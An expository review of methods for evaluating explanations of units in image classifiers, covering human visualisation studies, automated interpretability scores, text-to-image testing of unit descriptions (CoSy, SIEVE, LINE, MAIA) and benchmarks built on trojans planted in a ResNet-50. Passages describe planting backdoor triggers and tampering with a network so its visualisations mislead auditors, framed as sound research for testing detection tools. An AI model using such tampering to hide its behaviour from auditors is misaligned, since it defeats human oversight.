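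The study recruited 323 crowd workers, and the main analysis used 50 in each of five groups. Each worker made 18 choices that counted. Four groups had nine reference images each. Depending on the group, these were visualisations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The fifth group had no reference images.

Workers with visualisations were right 67 per cent of the time, the other three groups with references scored between 66 and 67 per cent, and workers without references scored 60 per cent. By the guessing formula, the visualisations raised the share of known answers from 20 to 34 per cent. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63 per cent, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, because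 two of the authors took the same test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

The visualisations therefore showed no advantage in the task where isolating the cause should have helped most. But the photographs also lost the lead they had in the earlier task. The change from laboratory participants to crowd workers can't explain this, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task with crowd workers and the photographs again helped more. The loss would be expected if part of the photographs' lead had come from features that merely accompany the one the unit responds to. The square was imprecise, though. It covers 16 per cent of an image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for InceptionV1, so it would often hide a dog's eye and much of its face together.

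### Units from nine networks

In their 2023 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues again asked people to choose between two photographs, and extended the test to 767 units in nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 crowd workers, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. For each network and kind of reference image, 63 people made 40 choices each, covering 84 randomly chosen units with 30 responses per unit.

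Accuracy was around 80 per cent for all nine networks with photographs as references. It was lower with visualisations for each of the seven networks tested with both. The other two were vision transformers, for which Zimmermann and colleagues found no satisfactory way to make visualisations. Adversarial training substantially improved accuracy with visualisations for a ResNet-50, as earlier work had suggested it might, but accuracy with photographs was still much higher. Larger networks and larger training datasets did not generally improve results.

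The scores depended heavily on how extreme the two photographs were. For two of the networks, the experimenters replaced the photographs that activated the unit most and least with ones at the 99th and 1st percentiles of its activations. These were still near the extremes, but accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs as references. With less extreme choices, people who had visualisations did little better than chance.

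The harder version might have been unfair if a unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and to something else just below. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations, found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the unit probably behaves the same way across the range. This is weak evidence, because the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts could also have a smooth distribution. The harder version is a fair test of whether a visualisation predicts the unit's whole output, but it is harsh if the claim was only about the unit's strongest responses.

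All three experiments come from overlapping teams and relied on much the same visualisation method. Other ways of making the images might do better.

### A score that needs no people

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 like this would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let q⁺ be the photograph that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the other one, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongest and weakest reference images. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between one photograph and a set of references, the program computes

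d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and turns it into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/α))

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices. For example, if q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45, then d is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. With α = 0.16, the probability is 0.92. The published formula multiplies d by α, but with the published value of 0.16, no score could exceed about 0.65. Reported scores reach 0.99, so α presumably divides d.

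Zimmermann and colleagues set α using 5 per cent of the units from the 2023 comparison, then compared the scores with people's accuracy. The correlation was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. They estimated that even a perfect score would reach only 0.82 across units, because each unit had about 30 responses. When they used visualisations instead of photographs, without retuning, the correlation across networks was 0.95.

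They also tested the score on units that no one had yet judged. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to do the original task. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen ones. This is much stronger evidence than the first correlations because the predictions came before the responses.

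Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to survey more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 was the most interpretable by this measure, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). During a ResNet-50's training, its score peaked after the first pass through the photographs, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and later replaces them with more complex ones.

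A high interpretability score means only that the photographs that activate a unit look alike and differ from those that don't. The ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, apparently because its units responded to colour. A unit whose strongest photographs all show clocks would score high whether it responds to clocks or to curves, so the score doesn't show which explanation is right. The score shares this weakness with the task people did, because it closely reproduces their choices.

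### How visualisations can mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a visualisation has to reflect how the unit responds to photographs. They showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations show something unrelated while keeping its behaviour on photographs almost the same. A regulator auditing somebody else's network therefore shouldn't rely on visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues consider such tampering unlikely in most settings and present it mainly as proof that a unit's visualisation can differ from what the unit responds to in photographs.

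They then looked for a similar separation in an unmodified InceptionV1. They made visualisations for the units in its last layer, which each represent one known category, and compared the activations these images and photographs produced in every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different categories. Similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a visualisation of a cat resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. Similarity rose only in the final third.

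Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs, but the measurement supports a slightly weaker conclusion. It compares the ranking of activations across a whole layer, so units that respond to the background count as much as units that contribute to the "cat" score. A visualisation could activate the few units that matter for the score much as photographs do, yet differ in most of the others. Weighting each unit by its contribution to the category score would test this.

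### What a maximum leaves open

The last part of their argument is mathematical, and a weighted sum of two features illustrates it. Let a be the strength of a dog's snout in the image and b the strength of floppy ears, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b, and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b.

| Image | a | b | Snout-weighted unit | Ear-weighted unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
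| Weakest | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Snout only | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ears only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A perfect search would produce the same most activating and least activating images for both units. Even someone who saw these two images and knew their activations could not tell whether a snout without ears would activate the unit more than ears without a snout.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. A person who knows only a function's highest and lowest values, and where they occur, can guess halfway between the two values and never be wrong by more than half the difference between them. For neural networks in general, no other way of using that information is guaranteed to do better. The person can't even be sure of telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function is convex, or that it never falls as any pixel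 gets brighter, does not help. Among the kinds of function they considered, full guarantees exist only for constants and for straight-line functions of a single variable.

The example depends on letting both features reach full strength at once. If a² + b² could not exceed 1, the image that most activates the first unit would have a = 0.99 and b = 0.11, which reveals the weights. The same limit doesn't reveal the suppression in the two-edge unit. That unit responds most at a = 1 and b = 0, and so does a unit that ignores the crossing edge and computes a / (1 + a). Both have a maximum of 0.5 and a minimum of zero, but at a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 the two-edge unit's activation is 0.25 and the other unit's is 0.375. The right limit can therefore make the maximum very informative for a weighted sum, but the maximum may still not reveal suppression in a unit that divides by other features.

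These worst-case results show that some other function would fit the same pictures, but not that trained networks often contain such functions. People who got 82 per cent right with visualisations had clearly learned something from them about typical units, at least at the extremes.

### Visualisations as a source of hypotheses

One reply is that a visualisation is meant only to suggest what a unit does, and other experiments then test the suggestion. Geirhos and colleagues accept visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation, and recommend using them only alongside other methods such as example photographs. The work on curve detectors did this, pairing its synthesised images with drawings and labelled photographs that could have contradicted them.

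The human experiments don't count strongly against this use. They measured how well people predicted activations after a brief look, whereas a researcher who gets a wrong idea from a picture can spend an afternoon drawing test images and then discard it. A visualisation that shows a curve without a clock may be useful even if most visualisations are confusing. But accepting this reply means giving up the original claim that the picture isolates the cause by itself.

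### Feature accentuation

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes an attempt to keep visualisations closer to photographs. The search starts from a real photograph x₀ instead of noise, and looks for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λ ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the unit's activation and h is the list of activations in a chosen layer. The second term is a penalty for moving away from how the network processes the original photograph. Each step applies the same random crops and noise to both images before comparing them. The result exaggerates whatever in the photograph raises the activation. In one misclassified picture of archery, accentuating the network's answer, "chainsaw", turned the arrows' orange tips into a handle and their grey shafts into a blade. Researchers have also shown accentuated images to monkeys.

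The settings matter here as well. If λ is too small, new objects appear all over the image, and if it is too large, hardly anything changes. A penalty on the pixels allows only faint patterns, while one on a very deep layer lets in distortions, so the method works best with the penalty on a fairly early layer. The search can also add a feature that the network did not detect in the original image. For example, accentuating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produces parts of a bus. So that viewers don't mistake such additions for something the network detected, the method covers the result with a mask that reveals only the regions that contributed to the original activation, with contributions measured on a scale set by many other photographs.

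In a path comparison much like the earlier one, accentuated images resembled photographs of their category even more than those photographs resembled one another. This fixes the fault that Geirhos and colleagues measured, but the method penalises images for moving away from a real photograph's activations, so a good score is partly built in. A good score also doesn't show that a viewer will draw the right conclusion from the picture.

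A small human experiment tested that directly, using deliberately hard photographs that strongly activated a unit but that the network represented differently from the unit's top examples. Participants had to choose which of two new images strongly activated the unit, when both resembled the photograph. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with the unit's top photographs and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021). However, the standard error of each average is about 5 percentage points, so the 2.5-point lead over photographs could easily be due to chance, and even the 8-point lead over no explanation is not significant on those figures. The p-value may come from a different way of grouping the responses. Accentuation gave the best result 22 times, the top photographs 14 times and no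 explanation 17 times.

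## Written descriptions of units tested on generated images

A written phrase such as "striped fur" can also explain a unit, but it does not come with an image to compare others with. Collecting photographs for every phrase a labelling program might produce would be slow, so researchers generate the test images with a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion.

### Scoring a phrase

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) made this into a standard test. Before then, researchers often judged a description by comparing it with what people wrote about the photographs that activated the unit most. A curve detector described as "clock" could score highly if those photographs showed clocks.

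The new test puts the phrase into a request such as "realistic photo of a close up of striped fur" and generates 50 images. It then records the unit's activations on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control:

AUC = (pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation) / (all pairs)

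Suppose four images of striped fur produce activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and five controls produce 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. Pairing each striped-fur image with each control gives 20 pairs. The 0.9 exceeds all five controls, the 0.7 and the 0.6 exceed four each, and the 0.2 exceeds two, so the AUC is 15/20 = 0.75. An irrelevant phrase should score about 0.5.

The AUC does not measure the size of the difference. It would be 1 if every generated image activated the unit more than every control did, however small the margin. Kopf and colleagues therefore also report the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the controls. Here that is (0.60 − 0.34)/0.32, or about 0.8.

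The test has been used to compare programs that label units. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to pick the best match from a list of words, INVERT picks from a dataset's category labels, and MILAN writes free descriptions. For 50 units near the end of a ResNet-50, the average AUC was 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.96 for INVERT and 0.44 for MILAN. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses its labels by their AUC on photographs. MILAN often wrote phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to draw, so its score reflects the limits of the image generator as well as the quality of the descriptions.

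### From testing descriptions to finding them

CoSy scores a finished description, but a researcher who got a poor result would revise the description and try again. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that automates this cycle. MAIA gives a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, tools for finding the photographs that activate a unit most and for generating and editing images. The model proposes a description, runs an experiment on the unit, and uses the result to plan the next one. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, including for artificial units whose correct descriptions the researchers knew.

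An agent that plans its own experiments can be unreliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA for about 10 units in a ResNet-50 and 20 in a vision transformer because the first run produced no description. *AnyBottle* (2026), which also uses MAIA, prompts it for a conclusion after 25 rounds. Two methods from 2026, SIEVE and LINE, follow a fixed procedure instead.

### SIEVE

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a method designed around the concern that some units have no clear function, so any description of them would mislead. Its three steps follow an order taken from neuroscience.

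SIEVE selects each unit whose 99th percentile activation on photographs, divided by its median activation, is above 10. A unit with a 99th percentile of 3.0 passes if its median is 0.2, which gives a ratio of 15, but fails if its median is 0.5, which gives a ratio of 6. SIEVE then takes the 20 photographs that most activate each selected unit.

In the hypothesise step, the method crops each photograph to the region where the unit is most active. It then groups similar crops, so that a unit that responds to several things can have several descriptions. For each group, CLIP picks the two best phrases from a fixed list.

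In the verification step, a text-to-image model generates images for each phrase. The activation rate is the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the photographs do. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the top photographs had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for the first phrase and 0.26 for the second, so the generated images distinguished between two explanations that the photographs had not.

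The table shows the mean activation rates for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Mean activation rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0 |
| MILAN | 46.1 |
| FALCON | 46.3 |
| WWW | 50.2 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.5 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9 |
| SIEVE without verification | 72.9 |
| SIEVE | 86.3 |

Ji and colleagues say that SIEVE's descriptions activate their units about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. Part of this lead comes from how they calculate the average. They find the mean activation rate over all the hypotheses, discard every hypothesis below it, and average the rest. If five hypotheses had rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, this filtering would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.8 without improving any description. They don't report filtering the other methods' descriptions in the same way.

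The version without verification is a fairer comparison, and its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 15 percentage points instead of 28. Even that lead may be partly due to the selection step, which removes units that are hard to describe. It would help to know how many descriptions are kept, and how they score on newly generated images not used to choose them.

### LINE

SIEVE can choose only from its list of phrases. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to propose new ones. It starts with the 1,000 ImageNet category names and finds the five whose photographs activate the unit most. It adds five random names and scores all ten on generated images. The language model is then given the phrases with their scores and proposes another. A text-to-image model generates five images of the new phrase, with varied camera angles and lighting, and the unit's average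 activation on them is the phrase's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one phrase to summarise the top three. LINE returns the phrase with the highest score.

Zaigrajew and colleagues show each step for a unit in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs labelled by scene. The table lists some of the phrases.

| Round | Phrase | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
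| Start | Pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The best phrase, "weightlifting", was not on the original list. But three of the ten rounds repeated phrases that already had scores, and after the third round the language model proposed only phrases about weights. The search did not reveal why pool tables activate the unit.

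Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the methods on 100 units in each of six networks. Besides the AUC, they reported a score that uses no generated images. To compute it, they used a model called SigLIP to rate how well each photograph matches the phrase, then correlated these ratings with the unit's activations.

| Method | AUC | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting list only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
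| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude from the correlations that LINE's descriptions fit the full range of a unit's activations. That seems much too strong, because a correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the variance. SigLIP's mistakes may partly explain the low correlation, but they don't explain why refining the phrases raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and left the correlation almost unchanged. In three of the six networks, the starting list alone had the higher correlation. Refinement seems to have found phrases that work better on generated images but describe the units little better on photographs.

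LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect also depends on the vocabulary CLIP-Dissect is given. Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it 20,000 common English words, but not the ImageNet category names that LINE starts with. Kopf and colleagues had included those names, and in their benchmark CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, close to LINE's 0.97 on a different sample of units. A bug in Describe-and-Dissect's published code also made its results too low on two of the networks.

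### Phrases that are too narrow or too broad

Testing a unit only on images that fit a description shows whether the unit responds to what the description names, but not whether it also responds to other things. The description "zebra" will therefore pass easily for a unit that responds to all striped fur.

The control photographs do little to correct this. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 categories. Suppose a description names one category, but ten others activate the unit just as strongly. Photographs from those ten make up 1 per cent of the controls, and generated images paired with them will have the higher activation about half the time. The AUC therefore falls by only about 0.005.

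Choosing the phrase with the highest average activation makes the problem worse. If the generator draws a broad category as a mixture of its kinds, the average for the category can't exceed the average for the kind that activates the unit most. For one unit in a ResNet-50, LINE chose "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, with an average activation of 2.91, over "bird", with 2.80. INVERT labelled the same unit "bird of prey", a category that excludes ptarmigans, yet both labels had an AUC of 0.99. For another unit, the three methods chose "terrapin", "python" and "turtle", again with an AUC of 0.99 each. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the test may favour specific phrases. When they joined LINE's top three phrases into one description, the average correlation on photographs rose from 0.047 to 0.072, which is consistent with the single phrases being too narrow.

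A phrase that is too broad can pass this test, because the generator may not draw the images that fit the phrase but don't activate the unit. If a request for a "striped animal" produces only zebras and tigers, for example, the phrase will pass even for a unit that ignores striped fish. Kopf and colleagues generated images of a ladybug and a pug, then of every broader term above them in WordNet, up to "entity". The images did not become more varied as the terms became broader.

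Two more sets of images can expose these errors. The first contains near misses, which keep most of what a fitting image shows but change one property, such as stripes to spots. If the unit stays active, that property was unnecessary and the phrase is too narrow. If the unit becomes inactive, any phrase that omits the property is too broad. The second set contains images that activate the unit without fitting the phrase. Here are both sets for an invented unit described as "striped fur".

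| Set | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the phrase | Zebra | 0.9 |
| Fits the phrase | Tiger | 0.8 |
| Fits the phrase | Tabby cat | 0.7 |
| Near miss | Leopard, with spots instead of stripes | 0.1 |
| Near miss | Grey horse, with no pattern | 0.1 |
| Near miss | Striped fish, with scales instead of fur | 0.1 |
| Near miss | Striped cotton shirt | 0.2 |
| Active without fitting | Striped woollen blanket | 0.8 |
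| Active without fitting | Shaggy striped rug | 0.7 |

Counting anything above 0.5 as active, five possible descriptions compare as follows.

| Description | Fitting images that activate the unit | Active images that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Striped fur | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Striped animal | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Striped surface | 5 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| Striped fuzzy surface | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

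The middle column measures generality and the last column measures purity. "Zebra", "striped fur" and "striped fuzzy surface" all get perfect scores if the test uses only images that fit the description. The near misses show that both the stripes and the fuzziness matter, and the blanket and rug show that the animal does not matter. The fractions depend on which images the tester includes, so they are better for finding a description's faults than for grading it.

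Image editing is a convenient way to make near misses. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), which builds on MAIA, has an editing tool for such controlled changes. A generator can't directly supply images that activate the unit but don't fit the description, because nobody knows what to request. The tester can instead take photographs that activate the unit and remove those that fit the description. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does part of this by testing each description on active examples that weren't used to write it. Its negative examples are random, however, so they will seldom include a near miss.

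### Errors from the generator

A generator sometimes leaves out what the phrase describes. If 30 per cent of the images show no striped fur and activate the unit no more than the controls do, a perfect description scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. In LINE's search on the Places365 unit, the phrase "weighted axis" was too abstract for the generator to draw properly, so the phrase's score of 0.16 is weak evidence about the unit. A person or a second model can check the images before they count towards the score.

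Generators also add things the phrase does not mention. A picture of weightlifting will often show a gym, and the unit that LINE labelled "weightlifting" belongs to a network trained to recognise scenes. The unit may respond to the gym instead of the weightlifting, which would fit its lower scores for a dumbbell, a barbell and iron. Pictures of an empty gym and of somebody lifting weights on a beach would test this.

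Generating more images may not remove recurring patterns such as a shared composition, and fifty images that share a composition are much weaker evidence than fifty varied ones. Kopf and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP, on a scale where identical images score 1. Two generated images of the same category averaged 0.89, while a generated image and a photograph of that category averaged 0.72.

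A third kind of error comes from the synthetic style of the images. *CIFAKE* (2023) describes a classifier trained to tell generated images from photographs. Its heatmaps indicate that it used the blurred background to identify a generated frog and the pattern of the radiator grille to identify a generated truck. A unit that responds to that kind of blur would be more active on generated images than on control photographs, whatever phrase they were made from. Using the same generator to make the controls, from unrelated phrases but with the same wording about angle and lighting, would remove much of this difference.

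The choice of generator also affects the results. LINE and the CoSy test both normally use Stable Diffusion XL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE's generator to FLUX and left the test unchanged, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, while the correlation on photographs stayed almost the same. The shared generator had therefore helped a little, but it did not account for LINE's lead over the other methods.

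Matching the generator to the network's training images is harder in specialised fields. Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, and the generated pictures differed visibly from those images in perspective and texture. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 75 per cent for this network, compared with 84 per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365.

### Checks with photographs and people

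Kopf and colleagues compared how output units with known categories in four networks responded to generated images and to photographs of the same categories. The generated images activated these units slightly more on average, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. Randomly chosen labels scored close to 0.5, so the synthetic style did not activate output units in general. It could still activate a particular unit in an earlier layer.

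Zaigrajew and colleagues started with photographs that activated a unit and used an image editor to remove the object LINE had named. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. This is good evidence that something in the edited region contributes to the activation, but the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the scene. Sometimes it also changed the image's resolution, which could lower the activation by itself. Removing a different object of similar size from the same photograph would show how much of the drop comes from the editing itself.

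When Ji and colleagues switched off a ResNet-50 unit that responded mainly to cats' eyes, accuracy fell mostly for cat categories. This is evidence that the description is relevant to the network's answers, though switching off a unit that responded to cats' ears might produce the same pattern.

Human raters have played a smaller part. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose the words of a prompt so that the generated images activate a unit. In a user study, 100 people compared these images, and images from an earlier method, with photographs on which heatmaps marked the important regions. People more often saw a resemblance in meaning or context with DEXTER's images, and in shape, texture or colour with the earlier method's. A closer test of a description would repeat the earlier task of choosing between two photographs, but give people only the phrase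 as a guide and include near misses among the options.

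## Checking the tests against known answers

Several tests described so far have faults, such as generators that add objects nobody asked for and cue-conflict images with textures that people can't name. These faults can lead a test to pass a wrong explanation (a false acceptance) or fail a right one (a false rejection). Measuring how often either error happens requires explanations already known to be right or wrong, and researchers rarely have these for units inside a trained network.

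False acceptance matters most when a program proposes many descriptions. Suppose 20 out of 100 descriptions are right, and a test passes 95 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. It passes 19 right descriptions and 24 wrong ones, so more than half of those it passes are wrong.

### Features planted in a network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created known answers by planting errors in a network. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on photographs that included a few altered or relabelled ones, so that it learned to connect a chosen feature, called the trigger, with a wrong category. Security researchers call such a planted connection a trojan. One trojan made the network label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". A tool for explaining the "cicada" score should therefore help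 a person discover the fork.

There were twelve triggers, four of each kind. A patch trigger is a small picture, such as a smiley or a green star, pasted somewhere in the photograph. A style trigger gives the whole photograph the texture of something else, such as jelly beans or wood grain. A natural-feature trigger is an object already in the photograph, such as a fork or a doughnut, so only the label changes. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any photograph, and the other half worked on only one category. The green star worked only on wallets, which it made the network label as orangutans. To teach the network this restriction, Casper and colleagues also added these triggers to photographs of other categories without changing the labels.

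They blurred the borders of the patches so that the network would not simply learn to respond to sharp edges. After the extra training, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.9 percentage points lower.

The patches caused the intended mistake in 92 to 98 per cent of test images and the styles in 82 to 100 per cent, but the natural objects did so in only 31 to 43 per cent. "A fork makes this network report a cicada" is therefore false for most photographs of forks. Forks also tend to appear with plates and food, so the network may have learned to respond partly to those. An answer built into the training data may not match what an imperfect network learned from it. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, addresses this problem by pairing its data with handcrafted networks, whose weights determine the right answer. The hand-built curve detectors could serve the same purpose,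 though a tool that works on a hand-built network may not work on a trained one.

### Sixteen attribution tools and an edge detector

An attribution tool scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's answer. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of these tools under favourable conditions, on images that already contained a patch trigger. They correlated each tool's map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, using 100 images and two networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. For comparison, they did the same with a plain edge detector.

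The edge detector ignores the network, yet only occlusion consistently beat it at locating the patch. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records how the score changes. Five other tools did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did no better.

Some of the low scores may be false rejections, because the mask marks the whole patch and the network may use only part of it. The patch covers about 8 per cent of the image. If the network used half of it and a tool marked exactly that half, the correlation would be 0.69 instead of 1. But this would hardly explain a score below an edge detector's, since an edge detector also marks edges all over the rest of the photograph.

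### What people recognised in synthesised images

Attribution tools can reveal a trigger only if somebody already has an image containing it. Feature-synthesis tools avoid this limitation by making their own images. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing feature-synthesis methods and two new ones. Each method produced 100 images for each trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. They asked 100 people per method which of eight options the images reminded them of, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

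Four of the existing methods were forms of feature visualisation. They visualised either the output unit for the wrong category or ten inner units that contributed to it, and represented the image either as a sum of waves or as the output of a small pattern-generating network. TABOR is designed to recover planted triggers. The adversarial patch method optimises a patch to cause the mistake when pasted into other photographs, and the last existing method does the same through an image generator. One of the new methods fine-tunes the generator instead, and the other, SNAFUE, searches real images for patches that activate the network in a similar way to the synthetic ones. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

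| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner units, waves | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Output unit, waves | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, pattern network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Output unit, pattern network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Patch from a generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Patch from a fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
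| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

With eight options, an accuracy of 47 per cent means that people knew the answer about 39 per cent of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Showing the images from all nine methods together did not help significantly. The ranking of the best methods is uncertain because the generator method's scores ranged from 1 to 99 per cent across only twelve triggers, which gives its average a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

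Some images led people to the wrong answer. When the 100 participants saw visualisations of the output unit made with the pattern network, none chose the correct answer when the trigger was elephant skin or wood grain. A hundred people guessing would almost never all be wrong, so the images must have looked more like one of the wrong options. It was also hard to predict which method would work. For the fork, 98 per cent of people answered correctly with the generator method's images, compared with 1 per cent with the fine-tuned version's.

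Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, and measured its average confidence in the right option. CLIP's confidence was lowest (0.06) for the method that had helped people most, and highest (0.21) for a method with which people had done no better than guessing. An automated benchmark based on CLIP would have ranked the methods almost in reverse. The DreamSim score for units had closely matched people's choices, but CLIP's confidence did not, so each automated judge needs to be compared with people on the task it will be used for.

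A later competition used the same benchmark. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that the entries set a new record, but that helping people identify planted features reliably is still difficult.

### Whether planted features are too easy to find

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a planted trigger tends to be strongly connected to its category, so finding one may be much easier than finding a fault a network acquired in ordinary training. If so, success on the benchmark is weaker evidence for a tool and failure stronger evidence against it. They are more cautious about interpreting failure, partly because they used only twelve triggers and relied on multiple-choice questions.

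The results don't show that a trigger is easier to find when it is more strongly connected to the mistake. The natural objects caused the mistake least often, yet the three best methods did best on them. The styles almost always caused the mistake, and no method reliably revealed them. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the answer options were words for the natural objects and pictures for the other triggers.

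A more serious objection is that planted features are too isolated. A star pasted at a random place is unrelated to the rest of the photograph, but the curves that activate a curve detector often belong to clocks. A tool could find every pasted star and still mistake a curve detector for a clock detector. The fork is a more realistic case, but establishing what the network had learned would require photographs of forks without plates and plates without forks.

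*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes this kind of confusion in directions found by training a classifier to separate images that contain a concept from images that don't. Its direction for "building" also responded to sky, and its direction for "car" also responded to roads. Either direction could score well on photographs in which the two usually appear together, and a wrong explanation would then pass the test. A better benchmark would include planted features that usually appear with something else, and use separate images to check which of the two the network had learned.

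### Scoring a description against a unit

A researcher can also start with a correct description and deliberately make it worse, instead of changing the network. Oikarinen and colleagues did this to check the metrics for scoring descriptions of units. They found that evaluations from 19 earlier studies could be expressed as a metric that compares two lists. One list contains the unit's activation on each image, and the other records whether each image contains the concept in the description.

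For the simplest metrics, an image counts as active if its activation is among the highest few per cent. Let N be the number of images, A the number that are active, C the number labelled with the concept, and B the number that are both. Then

recall = B / A

precision = B / C

IoU = B / (A + C − B)

F1 = 2B / (A + C)

accuracy = (N − A − C + 2B) / N

Precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit, so it measures generality. Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept, so it measures purity. IoU (intersection over union) and F1 fall if more images contain the concept without activating the unit, or activate the unit without containing the concept. Asking people whether a description fits the images that most activate a unit measures only recall, so an overly broad description can get a perfect score.

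Other metrics use the activations without a cut-off. They include the correlation between the two lists, the difference between the average activations of labelled and unlabelled images, and the AUC from the tests on generated images, which Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC. They use "AUC" alone for the reverse, which is how well the labels predict whether the unit is active.

### Removing correct labels and adding wrong ones

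The missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues deletes half of the correct labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. Their extra-labels test adds as many wrong labels as correct ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A useful metric should give a lower score in both cases. They counted a fall only if it was larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90 per cent of units in every version of the tests.

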